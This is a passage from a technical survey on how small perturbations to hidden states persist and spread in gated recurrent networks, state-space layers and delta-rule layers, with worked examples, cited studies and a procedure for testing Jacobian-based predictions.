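For the same reason, the effect of a perturbation over many steps need not have low rank. In the plain network, everything the recurrent weights add lies along the original output vectors. In the GRU, unequal gates rotate these contributions into new directions at each step, so the low-rank part of the product can gain up to two directions per step. The number of directions that matter depends on how quickly the gates erase the older ones.

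### Carry-over in place of the unit time constant

With gating, a unit's time constant varies with its update gate. If the gate stays at z and the recurrent weights contribute nothing, a perturbation to the unit decays with a time constant of −1/ln z steps.

| Carry-over per step | Half-life in steps | Share left after 10 steps | Share left after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.1% | Practically none |
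| 0.9 | 6.6 | 35% | 0.003% |
| 0.99 | 69 | 90% | 37% |
| 0.999 | 693 | 99% | 90% |

In an LSTM, the forget gate plays this role for the cell state c. Small changes follow

δcₜ = fₜ ⊙ δcₜ₋₁ + Gₜ δhₜ₋₁

δhₜ = oₜ ⊙ φ′(cₜ) ⊙ δcₜ + o′ₜ ⊙ φ(cₜ) ⊙ (Wᵒ δhₜ₋₁)

where Gₜ combines the recurrent matrices of the forget gate, the input gate and the candidate memory, each scaled by the current gates and slopes. A perturbation of the cell state first has to pass the output gate to reach h, and the four recurrent matrices read only h. If they don't read the resulting change, each unit's perturbation shrinks by the product of its forget gates and nothing else happens to it.

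In a plain network without a leak, a perturbation that has no effect through the recurrent weights disappears after one step. In an LSTM with forget gates at 0.99, half of it remains after 69 steps. It has not spread to other units, but a change in the gates at any of those steps may let it affect them. A closed output gate can also keep a perturbation from reaching other units until the gate opens.

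A gate's average value is a poor predictor of how long a disturbance lasts. If a forget gate is at 0.999 for nine words and 0.1 for the tenth, its average is 0.91. Applying that average at every word would leave 39% of the disturbance after ten words, but the fraction that actually survives is the product of the gate values, 0.099, or about 10%.

The recurrent loop adds to the carry-over, by different amounts in the two designs. Near a resting state at zero, with equal gates across units and an overlap λ in the candidate weights, activity along m is multiplied at each step by z + (1 − z)rλ in a GRU and f + ioλ in an LSTM. With λ = 0.9, r = 1 and a carry-over of 0.99, the GRU's factor is 0.999, so a disturbance decays with a time constant of about 1,000 steps. This is the familiar τ/(1 − λ), with τ at about 100 steps. With the same overlap and carry-over, and input and output gates at 0.5,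 the LSTM's factor is 1.215, so the disturbance grows by about a fifth at each step until saturation limits it. The GRU's two gate factors, z and 1 − z, add up to one, so a unit that retains its state for long also takes in little that is new at each step. The LSTM's f and i have no such constraint, so an LSTM can be unstable even when the overlap is below 1.

### Two inputs in a two-unit network

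A GRU with two units shows how much the order of inputs can matter. Its candidate weights have rank one, with m = (1, 0) and n = (2, −2), so unit 1 receives its own activity minus that of unit 2. The gates depend only on the input, the update gates stay at 0.5, and the state is at zero, where the slopes are 1. Input A opens both reset gates. Input B closes the reset gate of unit 2. The two Jacobians are

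```
L(A)  =   1   −0.5        L(B)  =   1    0
          0    0.5                  0    0.5
```

Both have eigenvalues of 1 and 0.5, so the eigenvalues don't distinguish the two inputs. If a push raises both units by 1, its reading under input A is zero and it shrinks to (0.5, 0.5). Under input B, the effective selection vector is (2, 0), so the reading is 1 and the push becomes (1, 0.5).

| Inputs after the push | Change after two steps | What remains if input A then continues |
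|---|---|---|
| A, A | (0.25, 0.25) | Nothing |
| A, B | (0.5, 0.25) | 0.25 in unit 1 |
| B, A | (0.75, 0.25) | 0.5 in unit 1 |
| B, B | (1, 0.25) | 0.75 in unit 1 |

A single B at the second step leaves a quarter of the push in unit 1 permanently, whereas the Jacobian computed under input A implies that the push disappears. Averaging the Jacobians for A and B gives 0.625 for unit 1 after two steps, which is wrong for both orders.

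### Where one Jacobian is enough

One fixed Jacobian is still a reasonable guide if the input is steady and the gates hardly move, or if the prediction covers only a few steps. Small errors in the carry-over compound slowly at first. If the gate averages 0.98 and the prediction uses 0.99, the true disturbance is 95% of the predicted one after 5 steps and 36% after 100.

Some trained text classifiers come close to these conditions. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, trained LSTMs, GRUs and plain recurrent networks to classify reviews as positive or negative. They searched each network for states that barely change when the input is zero, found about 500, and computed the local Jacobian at each. In the LSTM they describe most fully, these states lay along a line, and the network's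 position on that line represented the sentiment of the review so far. Positive words pushed the state one way and negative words the other, while neutral words had much smaller effects.

The slowest pattern at these states had a time constant of roughly 1,000 words, and the next two had time constants of roughly 100 words. The reviews averaged about 175 words, so over an average review a disturbance in the slowest pattern would keep about 84% of its size, and one in either of the next two would keep about 17%. Disturbances in most other directions faded much sooner. This resembles the low-rank picture, with one dominant direction of memory and a left eigenvector that determines what enters it, even though the network has four sets of gate weights.

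The linear approximation predicted the next state with low error, but each prediction started from the true state, so the test covers only one step. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) describes the same approach for classifiers with more classes, where the line becomes a surface with one fewer dimension than there are classes.

### Words that change the effect of later words

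A line of resting states cannot explain how a network handles a phrase such as "not bad". In *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) shuffled the words of each review. Their GRU lost about 4% in accuracy and then did about as well as a model that only counts words, so its advantage over that model came from word order.

They looked for words that change the network's sensitivity to the next word. For each of the 10,000 most common words, they measured how much the word changed the input Jacobian, which maps a small change of input to a change of state. Words such as "not", "never" and "definitely" changed it most. These words moved the state off the line, mostly within a plane that held 96.2% of the variance in the resulting states. The state then drifted back, with average time constants of 2.6 and 4.3 words in the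 plane's two directions.

According to the Jacobian at zero input, a perturbation in this plane fades within a few words and doesn't affect the verdict. But if "great" arrives before the perturbation fades, the network processes the word differently, and the difference goes into the slow direction, where it can last for the rest of the review. The same mixed derivative describes how a perturbation changes the effect of a word and how a word changes the effect of a perturbation. A Jacobian computed at the real word includes this interaction, which the Jacobian at zero input omits.

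Maheswaranathan and Sussillo tested the plane by removing the state's component within it at every step. This disrupted the effects of context but left the accumulation of positive and negative words intact, which is good evidence that the network needs these directions, even though the first two principal components of its activity do not include them. In a milder test, they removed the same component only from the network's learned starting state, which gave extra weight to the opening words. Accuracy on the test set fell by 0.17 percentage points, or 68 reviews, while removing a random plane had no effect.

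The change in sensitivity was approximately low-dimensional. A model in which the input Jacobian varies in proportion to the state's position along one, two or three directions captured 83%, 96% and 98% of the Jacobian's variation, respectively. Other gated networks, including an LSTM, responded similarly to such words, but the plain network hardly did. So a small set of directions may still be enough to predict how perturbations spread in a gated classifier, if it includes those that change how the network responds to its input.

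### Switching between local linear models

If no single Jacobian is accurate for a whole sequence, we could switch between several. The usual method takes the Jacobian at the nearest resting state, but has no reliable rule for choosing that state. According to *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (Smith, Linderman and Sussillo, 2021), running this approximation forward for many steps accumulates enough error that the predicted path diverges from the real one.

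They therefore trained a second network alongside the original. At each step it outputs a point near a resting state, and the original network's Jacobian at that point gives the next linear update. Penalties during training keep these points close to real resting states and the linear model close to the original network. The linear model could then run through whole 25-step trials without correction, and its error was much smaller than the usual method's error over single steps.

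On context-dependent integration, the model used one line of resting states in each context, always with a single eigenvalue of 1. The left eigenvector, which Smith and colleagues call the selection vector in the older sense of the term, differed between contexts. In each context it overlapped strongly with the relevant input and was nearly orthogonal to the irrelevant one. In a GRU that stored three bits, the left eigenvectors at each of the eight memory states responded only to inputs that would flip a bit. Predicting how perturbations spread in such networks requires knowing the current context or memory, but it may not require a new Jacobian at every step.

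Training the two together changes the original network, which is a drawback for anyone who wants to understand an existing one. A GRU trained normally on the three-bit task had eight stable states with unstable ones between them. After joint training, it had eight states that were only marginally stable, so small disturbances would fade much more slowly in some directions. The same happened when joint training started from the normal GRU's weights. The resulting model therefore describes the retrained network accurately, but its predictions may not hold for the normally trained one.

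Switching is sometimes unnecessary. When Smith and colleagues fitted a GRU-based model to recordings from 202 neurons in a reaching monkey, the linear model used the same eigenvalues and eigenvectors at every time step of every trial.

### Gates in networks with random weights

Theory for random weights addresses whether long persistence needs careful tuning or comes easily to gated networks, which can't be determined from trained examples. Chen, Pennington and Schoenholz (2018), in *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of RNNs*, calculated the longest time over which a newly initialised network can remember an input, and found that gated networks are trainable over a much wider range of settings than plain ones. Can and colleagues point out that this theory draws new weights at every step, as if the network were feedforward. When they kept the weights fixed, they found that the GRU's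 update gate and the LSTM's forget gate gather the Jacobian's eigenvalues near 1, where perturbations fade slowly. The other gates mainly affect how large the eigenvalues can get, and therefore the network's stability.

Krishnamurthy, Can and Schwab (2020), in *Theory of gating in recurrent neural networks*, extend this to a network in continuous time:

dh/dt = σᶻ ⊙ [−h + J(φ(h) ⊙ σʳ)] + I(t)

Here a unit changes slowly when its update gate σᶻ is low, and the output gate σʳ scales what each unit sends to the others. If σᶻ is 0.01, the unit's own time constant is 100 times as long as when the gate is fully open.

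The main result is for update gates that act like switches, either almost open or almost closed. Without biases, about half of them are closed at any time, and each closed gate contributes an eigenvalue of zero, which in continuous time means a disturbance that neither grows nor fades. The gates also suppress most of the growth that random weights would otherwise cause. With output gates fixed at one half, the network normally becomes chaotic when the gain of φ exceeds 2, but switch-like update gates keep it at the border of stability up to a gain of about 6.2, so long memory doesn't require fine tuning.

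In a simulation, Krishnamurthy and colleagues applied an input for 10 time constants. Its trace remained long after the input ended if the input pointed along a slow eigenvector, and decayed quickly otherwise. This resembles the contrast between read and unread pushes in a low-rank network, but here the weights are full-rank and random, and the trace persists because of which gates happen to be closed. A different state or input closes other gates, making other directions slow.

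Gates can also erase a memory they have been holding. In the theory, briefly closing the output gates lets the state decay to zero. Sending a positive input to the update gates for 20 time units instead made the network chaotic, which scrambled the stored state. Although input usually makes a plain random network less chaotic, a constant input to the units themselves can turn a stable network chaotic when the output gates are steep and the gain is just below 2. A perturbation that was fading would then grow, without any change in the weights.

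This theory describes random networks, and training may move a network far from these regimes. Its best support from trained networks is that the text classifiers developed lines of nearly stable states.

### Gates on whole loops

The gates so far act on single units, which is why they turn the output and selection vectors. Costacurta, Bhandarkar and colleagues (2024), in *Structured flexibility in recurrent neural networks via neuromodulation*, study a network whose gates act on whole rank-one components instead. The idea comes from chemicals such as dopamine, which alter the strength of connections in the brain. A small second network produces one signal sₖ(t), between 0 and 1, for each component, and the recurrent weights at time t are

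W(t) = Σ sₖ(t) m⁽ᵏ⁾n⁽ᵏ⁾ᵀ

(The factor 1/N is absorbed into the vectors.) Suppose that the units are linear, each output vector equals its selection vector, and these vectors are orthogonal and of length one. Without input, activity along component k then follows

wₖ(t) = wₖ(0) exp(−∫₀ᵗ (1 − sₖ(t′)) dt′/τ)

With a signal of 0, activity decays with the unit's time constant τ, and with a signal of 1 it persists indefinitely. If τ = 10 ms, a signal of 0.9 for 50 ms leaves 61% of a disturbance, and if the signal then drops to 0, the rest fades within a few tens of milliseconds. If one step lasts exactly τ, the update becomes wₜ = sₜ ⊙ wₜ₋₁ plus input, which has the same form as an LSTM's cell-state update with s as the forget gate. Costacurta and colleagues also prove that, under suitable assumptions, an LSTM can reproduce the dynamics of such a network.

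Gating loops affects perturbations much more simply than gating units does. The gating signals change how long each loop sustains a perturbation, but if the units are linear, they never rotate a selection vector. A perturbation orthogonal to all the selection vectors therefore has no effect on the loops, whatever the signals are, unless it also reaches the second network. We can still tell from the weights which perturbations can persist.

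These networks also learned tasks that were difficult for plain low-rank networks. In one task, the network received an index and then 25 numbers, and had to report the number at that index. Versions with feedback to the second network solved it, as did LSTMs, while plain low-rank and full-rank networks with the same number of parameters mostly failed. In a network with eight components, some signals switched between 0 and 1 at a time that depended on the index. A disturbance just before such a switch would probably have a very different effect from one just after it, but Costacurta and colleagues did not apply disturbances. Their largest networks had about 100 units.

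### Temporal rank

Multiplying Jacobians along a sequence also shows how many separate past inputs can still influence the state. Dobson and Ragni (2026), in *Temporal Rank in Recurrent Neural Networks*, place the derivatives of the current state with respect to every past input side by side in one wide matrix:

[∂hₜ/∂x₁, ∂hₜ/∂x₂, …, ∂hₜ/∂xₜ]

They then track its stable rank, a measure of effective rank defined earlier. Each block is a product of local Jacobians applied to the immediate effect of one input, so the stable rank describes perturbations of the input and gives little direct information about the rank of the weights.

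In plain networks with 200 units, the stable rank levelled off far below 200 within the 100-step runs. With an orthogonal recurrent matrix, which preserves the length of a disturbance, it rose for longer but also levelled off. Older inputs still had strong effects, but these pointed in increasingly similar directions, so the inputs were hard for the network to distinguish. The size of a surviving disturbance alone therefore does not show that the network still holds distinct information about its source.

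For comparison, they built a network that moves each input to a fresh block of units at every step. Its stable rank grew in proportion to the sequence length, and it learned to copy 10 symbols after a gap of 250 steps, which the other two could not do. Its recurrent matrix has only zero eigenvalues, like those of the feedforward chains discussed earlier, but with linear units the network holds every input at full strength until the blocks run out. The drawbacks are that its state grows with the sequence and never mixes its contents.

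Dobson and Ragni did not test gated networks, leaving them to future work. In the algebra above, a linear network of rank R with equal leaks and K input channels has a wide matrix of rank at most R + K, however long the sequence is. Unequal gates remove this limit because they change the direction of each input's trace differently as it ages. This suggests that a gated network with low-rank weights could have a high temporal rank.

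### How to find the horizon of a static prediction

The following test estimates how many steps a fixed Jacobian remains usable for in a given network. It requires access to the weights and a set of realistic input sequences.

1. Run the network on each sequence and store the state, the gates and the input at every step. For an LSTM, the state must include both c and h.
2. Choose a step and a small push δ. Run a second copy from the pushed state with the same inputs, and call the difference between the two runs after k steps dₖ. Repeat with a push half as large to check that dₖ halves.
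3. Make the static prediction by applying the Jacobian at the first step k times. If the aim is to test a published analysis, use the Jacobian at its resting state and zero input instead.
4. Make the path prediction by applying the Jacobians of the real sequence in order, Lₖ…L₂L₁δ. Standard software can do this one vector at a time, without building the matrices.
5. For each prediction, divide the length of its error by the length of dₖ. The horizon is the last step before this ratio first exceeds a limit chosen in advance, such as 20%. Stop once dₖ falls below 1% of the original push, because the ratio then means little.
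6. Add a prediction from the carry-over alone, using the product of the update or forget gates. If it does as well as the path prediction, the recurrent weights had little to do with how long the push lasted.
7. Compute the path prediction again with the recurrent matrices cut to low rank in the Jacobians, while keeping the stored states and gates of the full network. Any extra error comes from the cut.
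8. Repeat for many sequences, positions and pushes, and report the spread of horizons. In text, positions just before words like "not" deserve their own group.

Smith and colleagues measured error relative to the size of the whole state. That is too lenient for perturbations, because if a push changes the state by 1%, a prediction of no change has an error of only 1%. Dividing the error by dₖ avoids this.

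If the path prediction stays accurate after the static one has failed, the changing gates and slopes caused the failure, and predicting further ahead requires the coming inputs. If both fail at the same step, the push was probably too large for any linear method. In the two-unit example, with input A followed by B, the path prediction is exact for a small push, while the static one is off by 45% at the second step, so the static prediction's horizon is one step. If A continues instead, the static prediction never fails.

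## Perturbations in state-space and delta-rule models

In a GRU or LSTM, a perturbation can change the gates that determine how long it lasts. State-space and delta-rule layers avoid this complication because their update is linear in the state:

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜuₜ

Here uₜ is the layer's input. The transition matrix Aₜ and the input matrix Bₜ may depend on the input but not on the state. Two runs with the same input therefore use the same matrices, and the difference between them follows

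δhₜ = AₜAₜ₋₁ ⋯ A₁ δh₀

The local Jacobian is Aₜ itself, so this formula is exact for perturbations of any size.

Several large language models now consist mostly of such layers. Li, Lou and Li (2026) report in *GateSight* that 48 of the 64 layers in Qwen3.8-27B have a linear update. The other 16 are full-attention layers, which store an entry for every past token. Kimi says its K3 model has 2.8 trillion parameters, and according to the release text in 华尔街见闻's *Kimi K3开放日*, it has three delta-rule layers for every attention layer. Raschka (2026), in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, calls K3 essentially a scaled-up production version of the earlier Kimi Linear. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes another model with the same ratio.

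### The low-rank term in S4

Gu, Goel and Ré (2021), in *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces*, introduced S4, an early and influential state-space layer. It starts from the continuous-time equation dx/dt = Ax + Bu, with the same A at every moment, and takes the initial A from an earlier theory of memory called HiPPO. In that theory, the numbers in the state are coefficients of polynomials that together approximate the history of the input, and A updates them as time passes. For three coefficients, the matrix is

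```
        −1       0      0
A  =    −1.73   −2      0
        −2.24   −3.87  −3
```

The state matrix's eigenvalues are its diagonal entries, −1, −2 and −3, so every perturbation eventually decays. But a change in one coefficient also spreads to the later ones. Raising the first coefficient by 1 lowers the second by as much as 0.43 before both return to their unperturbed values.

The matrix contains a rank-one term, which we can separate out with the vector p = (1, √3, √5):

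A = −½·1 + K − ½ppᵀ

The 1 stands for the identity matrix. K is antisymmetric, so it rotates a perturbation without changing its length. With only the first two terms, every perturbation would shrink as e^(−t/2). The last term is a loop with p as its selection vector and −p/2 as its output vector, so its feedback is negative. The dot product of the two vectors is −4.5 here and −2,048 for a state with 64 coefficients. Wan and Rosenbaum's suppressive networks have the same arrangement. The loop makes the slowest perturbation fade twice as fast as it would otherwise.

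Splitting the HiPPO matrix into a rank-one term and a remainder made S4 fast enough to use. A diagonal matrix is easy to raise to high powers, but the change of basis that diagonalises the full HiPPO matrix contains numbers as large as 2^(4N/3), or about 5 × 10²⁵ for N = 64, which computers cannot handle accurately enough. Gu, Goel and Ré diagonalised only the remainder, which needs no large numbers. They then corrected for the rank-one term with the Woodbury identity, which gives the inverse of a diagonal-plus-low-rank matrix from the inverse of its diagonal part. For a sequence of length L, this reduced the number of operations from about N²L to roughly N + L, ignoring logarithmic factors.

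S4 is no evidence that training tends to produce low-rank weights, because the low-rank term's form is fixed in advance and training adjusts only its values. When Gu, Goel and Ré started from random matrices of the same form, the networks classified images poorly, so the researchers attributed S4's performance to the HiPPO starting values rather than the low-rank form. At first, it was not fully clear why those values worked, because *HiPPO* had derived the matrix for a system that changes over time, while S4 uses it in a fixed system. *How to Train Your HiPPO* (Gu, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) later showed that the fixed system also stores polynomial coefficients of the input's history, on an exponentially warped time axis.

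### Diagonal layers

Later state-space layers dropped the low-rank term. According to *State-Space Modeling in Long Sequence Processing* (2024), the diagonal models DSS and S4D matched S4's performance using only the diagonal part of the converted HiPPO matrix. S5 also has a diagonal transition matrix, but all input features feed one shared state instead of each having its own.

In a fixed diagonal layer, a perturbation of channel i becomes aᵢᵗ times its original value after t steps. If aᵢ is complex, its magnitude sets the decay and its angle sets the rotation. The perturbation doesn't spread to other channels of the state, even if the input enters all of them. With the HiPPO starting values and a step size Δ, a perturbation in any channel shrinks by a factor of e^(−Δ/2) per step. The time constant is 2,000 steps for Δ = 0.001 and 20 steps for Δ = 0.1.

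For a fixed matrix, whether channels are coupled or separate depends partly on the choice of basis, since S4's full matrix also becomes diagonal in some basis. If the matrix changes from token to token, usually no single basis makes all the matrices diagonal, so a change of basis can't remove the coupling.

Mamba keeps the matrix diagonal but makes the step size depend on the input, as *Mamba Modulation* (2025) describes. A channel with a fixed negative coefficient α keeps a share exp(αΔₜ) at token t, so after many tokens the remaining share is

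exp(α(Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₜ))

If α = −1 and the step size is 0.01 for 99 tokens, about 37% of a perturbation remains. A step size of 3 at the next token cuts this to 1.9%. Unlike in a GRU, the decay depends only on the layer's input, not on its state. *Mamba with Hierarchical Memory* (2026) identifies this cumulative decay as a limit on how well Mamba retains details from distant tokens.

Other models differ mainly in how many decay rates they have and whether the input controls them. According to *Elucidating the Design Space of Decay in Linear Attention* (2025), RetNet uses fixed rates, Mamba-2 computes one rate per head from the input, and GLA computes a separate rate for each channel. (A head is one of several parallel memories in a layer.)

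### The delta rule

In a delta-rule layer, the state is a matrix S that works like a table linking keys to values. Each token supplies a key k, a value v and a write strength β. The layer retrieves the value currently stored under the key, Sᵀk, and writes a fraction β of the difference between this and the new value:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + βₜkₜ(vₜ − Sₜ₋₁ᵀkₜ)ᵀ = (1 − βₜkₜkₜᵀ)Sₜ₋₁ + βₜkₜvₜᵀ

The delta-rule update is one step of gradient descent on the squared error between the retrieved value and the new value (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *State Rank Dynamics in Linear Attention LLMs*). DeltaNet is the basic delta-rule model.

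The new value cancels when we subtract an undisturbed run from a perturbed one, so the transition 1 − βkkᵀ acts on each column of the perturbation separately. If k has length one, the part along k is multiplied by 1 − β and the part orthogonal to k does not change. *Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics* (2026) also derives this result. The table shows what remains of the perturbation after three writes with the same key. The last two columns add a decay gate that multiplies the whole state by 0.9 at each token.

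| Write strength β | Along k | Orthogonal to k | Along k, with decay | Orthogonal to k, with decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 100% | 9% | 73% |
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 73% |
| 1.5 | −12.5% | 100% | −9% | 73% |

At β = 1, a single write replaces the stored value completely, including any error in it. At β = 1.5, the write overcorrects, so the perturbation changes sign with each write. The standard version keeps β between 0 and 1, as *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences* (2026) describes, but some versions allow values up to 2.

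In low-rank networks, perturbations orthogonal to the selection vector go unread and fade through the leak. DeltaNet reverses this rule. Its key acts as the selection vector, but perturbations orthogonal to the key persist because there is no leak to remove them. The rank-one term has negative feedback, so it erases the perturbations it reads instead of sustaining them.

In real text the key changes at every token, so perturbations can spread between key directions. Take k₁ = (1, 0), k₂ = (0.6, 0.8), β = 1 and a perturbation of (0, 1) to one column of S. A write with k₁ does not change the perturbation. A write with k₂ then turns it into (−0.48, 0.36), which changes the value stored under k₁. If the write with k₂ comes first, the write with k₁ removes that change and leaves (0, 0.36). The order of the keys therefore affects the perturbation's final direction and size. But when β is between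 0 and 2, no sequence of unit-length keys can make the perturbation larger than it was at the start, so DeltaNet cannot produce the transient growth seen in some low-rank networks.

How long a typical perturbation lasts depends on how widely the keys vary. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) relates the decay rate for independent keys to the eigenvalues of the average of kkᵀ. If the keys spread evenly over 128 dimensions and β is 0.5, a perturbation keeps on average 1 − 0.5/128 of its value per token, which gives a time constant of 256 tokens. If no key has a component along some direction, a perturbation in that direction lasts indefinitely.

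### Decay gates and their variants

Gated DeltaNet multiplies the whole transition by a gate α, one number per head, so a perturbation orthogonal to the keys also fades, at a rate the gate sets. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) points out that the gate lets the layer clear its memory but weakens everything stored there, rather than only the entry for the current key.

Kimi Delta Attention, the version in K3, gives each channel on the key side its own decay. Unequal decay can turn a perturbation towards the key even if the perturbation started orthogonal to the key, as unequal update gates do in a GRU. RWKV-7 combines channel-wise decay with a rank-one term whose output and selection vectors can point in different directions. DeltaProduct applies several delta-rule steps per token.

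| Layer | Transition | Push orthogonal to the current keys |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 1 − βkkᵀ | Stays unchanged |
| Gated DeltaNet | α(1 − βkkᵀ) | Keeps a share α |
| Kimi Delta Attention | (1 − βkkᵀ) diag(α) | Decays by channel, then loses any part now along k |
| RWKV-7 | diag(w) − κᵀ(κ ⊙ a), acting from the right | Decays by channel |
| DeltaProduct, two steps | (1 − β₂k₂k₂ᵀ)(1 − β₁k₁k₁ᵀ) | Stays unchanged |

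*FG²-GDN* (2026) gives the equations for the two gated versions of DeltaNet, and *SANE* (2026) gives the one for RWKV-7. In the RWKV-7 row, κ is a unit-length row vector, and w and a each contain one number between 0 and 1 per channel. A perturbation can briefly grow because the layer reads the state along κ but writes along κ ⊙ a. With κ = (0.6, 0.8), a close to (1, 0) and almost no decay, the perturbation (−0.6, 0.8) becomes about (−0.77, 0.8), which is 11% longer. DeltaNet's term is symmetric, so it cannot cause this growth.

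DeltaProduct can rotate a perturbation, because two reflections make a rotation. If β is 2 in both steps and the keys are 45 degrees apart, a perturbation in the plane of the keys turns by 90 degrees and keeps its full length. *Dissecting Linear Recurrent Models* (2026) describes this as an increase in the effective rank of the transition. (More precisely, the part that differs from the identity has higher rank. The transition itself already has full rank in DeltaNet unless β is exactly 1.)

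### From the state to later tokens

A perturbation that does not spread within the state can still affect the rest of the model. At each token, the layer outputs Sᵀq, where q is a query vector computed from the input. If the perturbation has the form abᵀ, with a on the key side and b on the value side, the output changes by (a·q)b. The keys determine how long the perturbation lasts, and the queries determine when it affects the output. It may have no noticeable effect for hundreds of tokens, then change the output when a query overlaps with a.

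The output then passes through projections that mix the channels and heads, which is how a perturbation spreads in a purely diagonal model. S4, for example, runs a separate copy of its state equation for each feature, and then a linear layer mixes the features.

The layers above take the changed output as input, so their keys, decay gates and write strengths may change. In those layers, the difference between the two runs is no longer a simple product of known matrices. In a hybrid model, a full-attention layer above also stores keys and values computed from the changed output. These entries have no built-in decay, so they can keep a trace of the perturbation after the recurrent layer has lost it.

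While the text is fixed, none of this returns to the layer where the perturbation started, because information moves only upwards at each token. The exact formula therefore still holds there. When the model generates the text, a perturbation can return to that layer by changing which token is chosen. Suppose the model always picks the most likely token, and the top token leads the next by 0.3 in score. A perturbation that narrows the gap by 0.2 doesn't change the text, but one that narrows it by 0.4 produces a different token. That token enters at the bottom of the model, changes the inputs to every layer and can alter the rest of the text.

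### Measured memory times

We can calculate the decay inside one layer from its gates and keys, but we have to measure the values that trained models produce. In Qwen3.8-27B, Li, Lou and Li recorded the decay gates of all 2,304 Gated DeltaNet heads on 2,428 documents and converted them into half-lives. The median was about 24 tokens, which would leave 6% of a perturbation after 100 tokens. But 293 heads had half-lives of at least 1,000 tokens, which would leave at least 93% after the same 100 tokens.

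The heads ranked from fastest to slowest in nearly the same order for every document, with rank correlations between documents of at least 0.99. Half-lives calculated from the weights, without running the model, gave almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.942. This is the closest result from a large language model to the idea that where perturbations last can be predicted from the weights alone, but it applies only to which head a perturbation is in, not to its direction within the head. The half-lives are also upper limits because they leave out erasure by the delta rule.

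Training on another task can lead to very different half-lives. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) examines single-layer models trained to copy sequences, a task that rewards keeping everything. Gated DeltaNet learned half-lives of more than a billion tokens. In Kimi Delta Attention, 43.7% of the key channels had half-lives below one token, while most of the rest retained information for a long time. Whether a perturbation survives even one token in that model therefore depends on which channels it affects.

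Other measurements concern the rank of the state, not the rank of the transition. Sun and colleagues tracked the rank of the states in Qwen3-Next by counting singular values larger than a ten-thousandth of the largest. The heads split into a low-rank and a high-rank group, and the split was similar across text, code and mathematics. They found that the model's reasoning depended on the low-rank heads, while many of the high-rank ones were redundant. *On State Reduction in Linear Attention* (2026) also reports states with low effective rank, measured as stable rank, in a DeltaNet with 370 million parameters. It relates the low rank to how unevenly the keys cover their space.

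The state holds the stored content and the transition determines what happens to it, so a low-rank state does not make the layer a low-rank network. But an uneven distribution of keys still matters for perturbations, because the delta rule would quickly erase a perturbation along a common key and barely touch one along a rare key, leaving the decay gate to remove it. Nobody seems to have tested this directly in these models.

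### Noise that a linear update cannot remove

In *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics*, Chung, Choi and Kim (2026) prove a more basic limitation of linear updates: a model that uses them to track state exactly cannot correct an error that moves it from one memory state towards another. Suppose such a model tracks the order of three objects as they change places. Swapping two objects and then swapping them back restores the original order, whatever it was, so the combined update must return each memory state to itself. Because the update is linear, it also preserves the difference between any two memory states, and a perturbation along that difference comes back at full size. A network with tanh units can correct such errors when they are small, because saturation makes the update shrink them around each memory state separately.

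They tested this by training small models on sequences of up to 60 swaps and other reorderings, and adding random noise to the state at step 20. The table shows one-layer models, and its last column gives the longest sequence on which a model was still at least 90% accurate.

| Model | Update | Step measured | Share of noise left | Longest sequence tracked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | Linear | 60 | 0.26 | Did not learn the task |
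| Mamba-3 | Linear | 60 | 0.94 | Did not learn the task |
| Negative Mamba | Linear | 100 | 0.47 | 100 |
| Token-gated network | Linear | 500 | 4 × 10¹¹ | 500 |
| tanh network | Nonlinear | 1,000 | 0.000005 | 1,000 or more |

Noise in Mamba faded with a time constant of about 30 steps, but any memory in the same channels would fade at the same rate. Gated DeltaProduct, the only one of four gated delta-rule models to learn the task with a single layer, retained 44% of the noise and could track 400 steps. The token-gated network amplified the noise enormously but did not fail immediately, because the distances between its memory states also grew. The size of a perturbation therefore doesn't reliably predict its effect on the output unless we compare it with those distances.

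The comparison also includes a tanh network whose recurrent matrix has rank two. With one layer, it tracked the objects for the full 1,000 steps, but it needed two layers to learn a related counting task. Chung and colleagues did not report how this network responded to injected noise, but its performance suggests that low rank need not prevent error correction if the units are nonlinear.

The theorem assumes exact tracking, but approximate models can work for a long time before errors build up. On parity, where the model only has to remember whether a count is odd or even, several linear models reached 1,000 steps. An error there can flip sign at each odd input without growing large enough to change the answer. These results don't measure how often language models face tasks that need this kind of correction.

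### Editing the state of a language model

In *WriteSAE*, Young (2026) perturbed the recurrent state of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model with Gated DeltaNet layers. Young first trained a dictionary of rank-one patterns with the same form as the model's own writes to that state. Replacing a write with a dictionary pattern changed the model's predictions less than deleting the write did in 92.4% of 4,851 cases. In RWKV-7, this was true in only 45.3% of cases.

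Young also derived a formula for how a perturbation abᵀ changes the score of a candidate next token. If a is nearly orthogonal to the later keys, only the decay gates act on the perturbation, so the change is approximately

G × (a·q) × (b·e)

where G is the product of the decay gates, q is the current query and e is the output vector for the token. The formula ignores what the layers above do to the change. It reached a median R² of 0.98, but this is weaker evidence than it appears. The main text describes the formula as having no fitted parameters, while the appendix explains that Young fitted G separately for each combination of prompt, pattern and token. A good fit therefore does not show that the gates predict the size of the effect.

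In a stricter test, Young used the formula to choose perturbations that should raise a particular token's score. The score moved in the predicted direction in 84.6% of 2,000 trials, but the correlation between predicted and measured changes was only 0.16. The formula also failed on Mamba-2 and on one head of the larger Qwen3.5-4B, where its predictions were less accurate than predicting the average every time. Much of this error could come from the layers above rather than from the decay inside the state.

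Larger edits clearly changed the generated text. Young wrote a chosen direction into the state at three consecutive tokens, with three times the strength of the model's own writes. Target tokens that the model had initially ranked between 100th and 1,000th appeared in all 300 continuations of 20 tokens, up from a third without the edit. Across all kinds of target, the rate rose only from 8.3% to 25%, and doubling the strength reduced it to 16.7%. The same method had no effect in 3,600 trials on Mamba-2.

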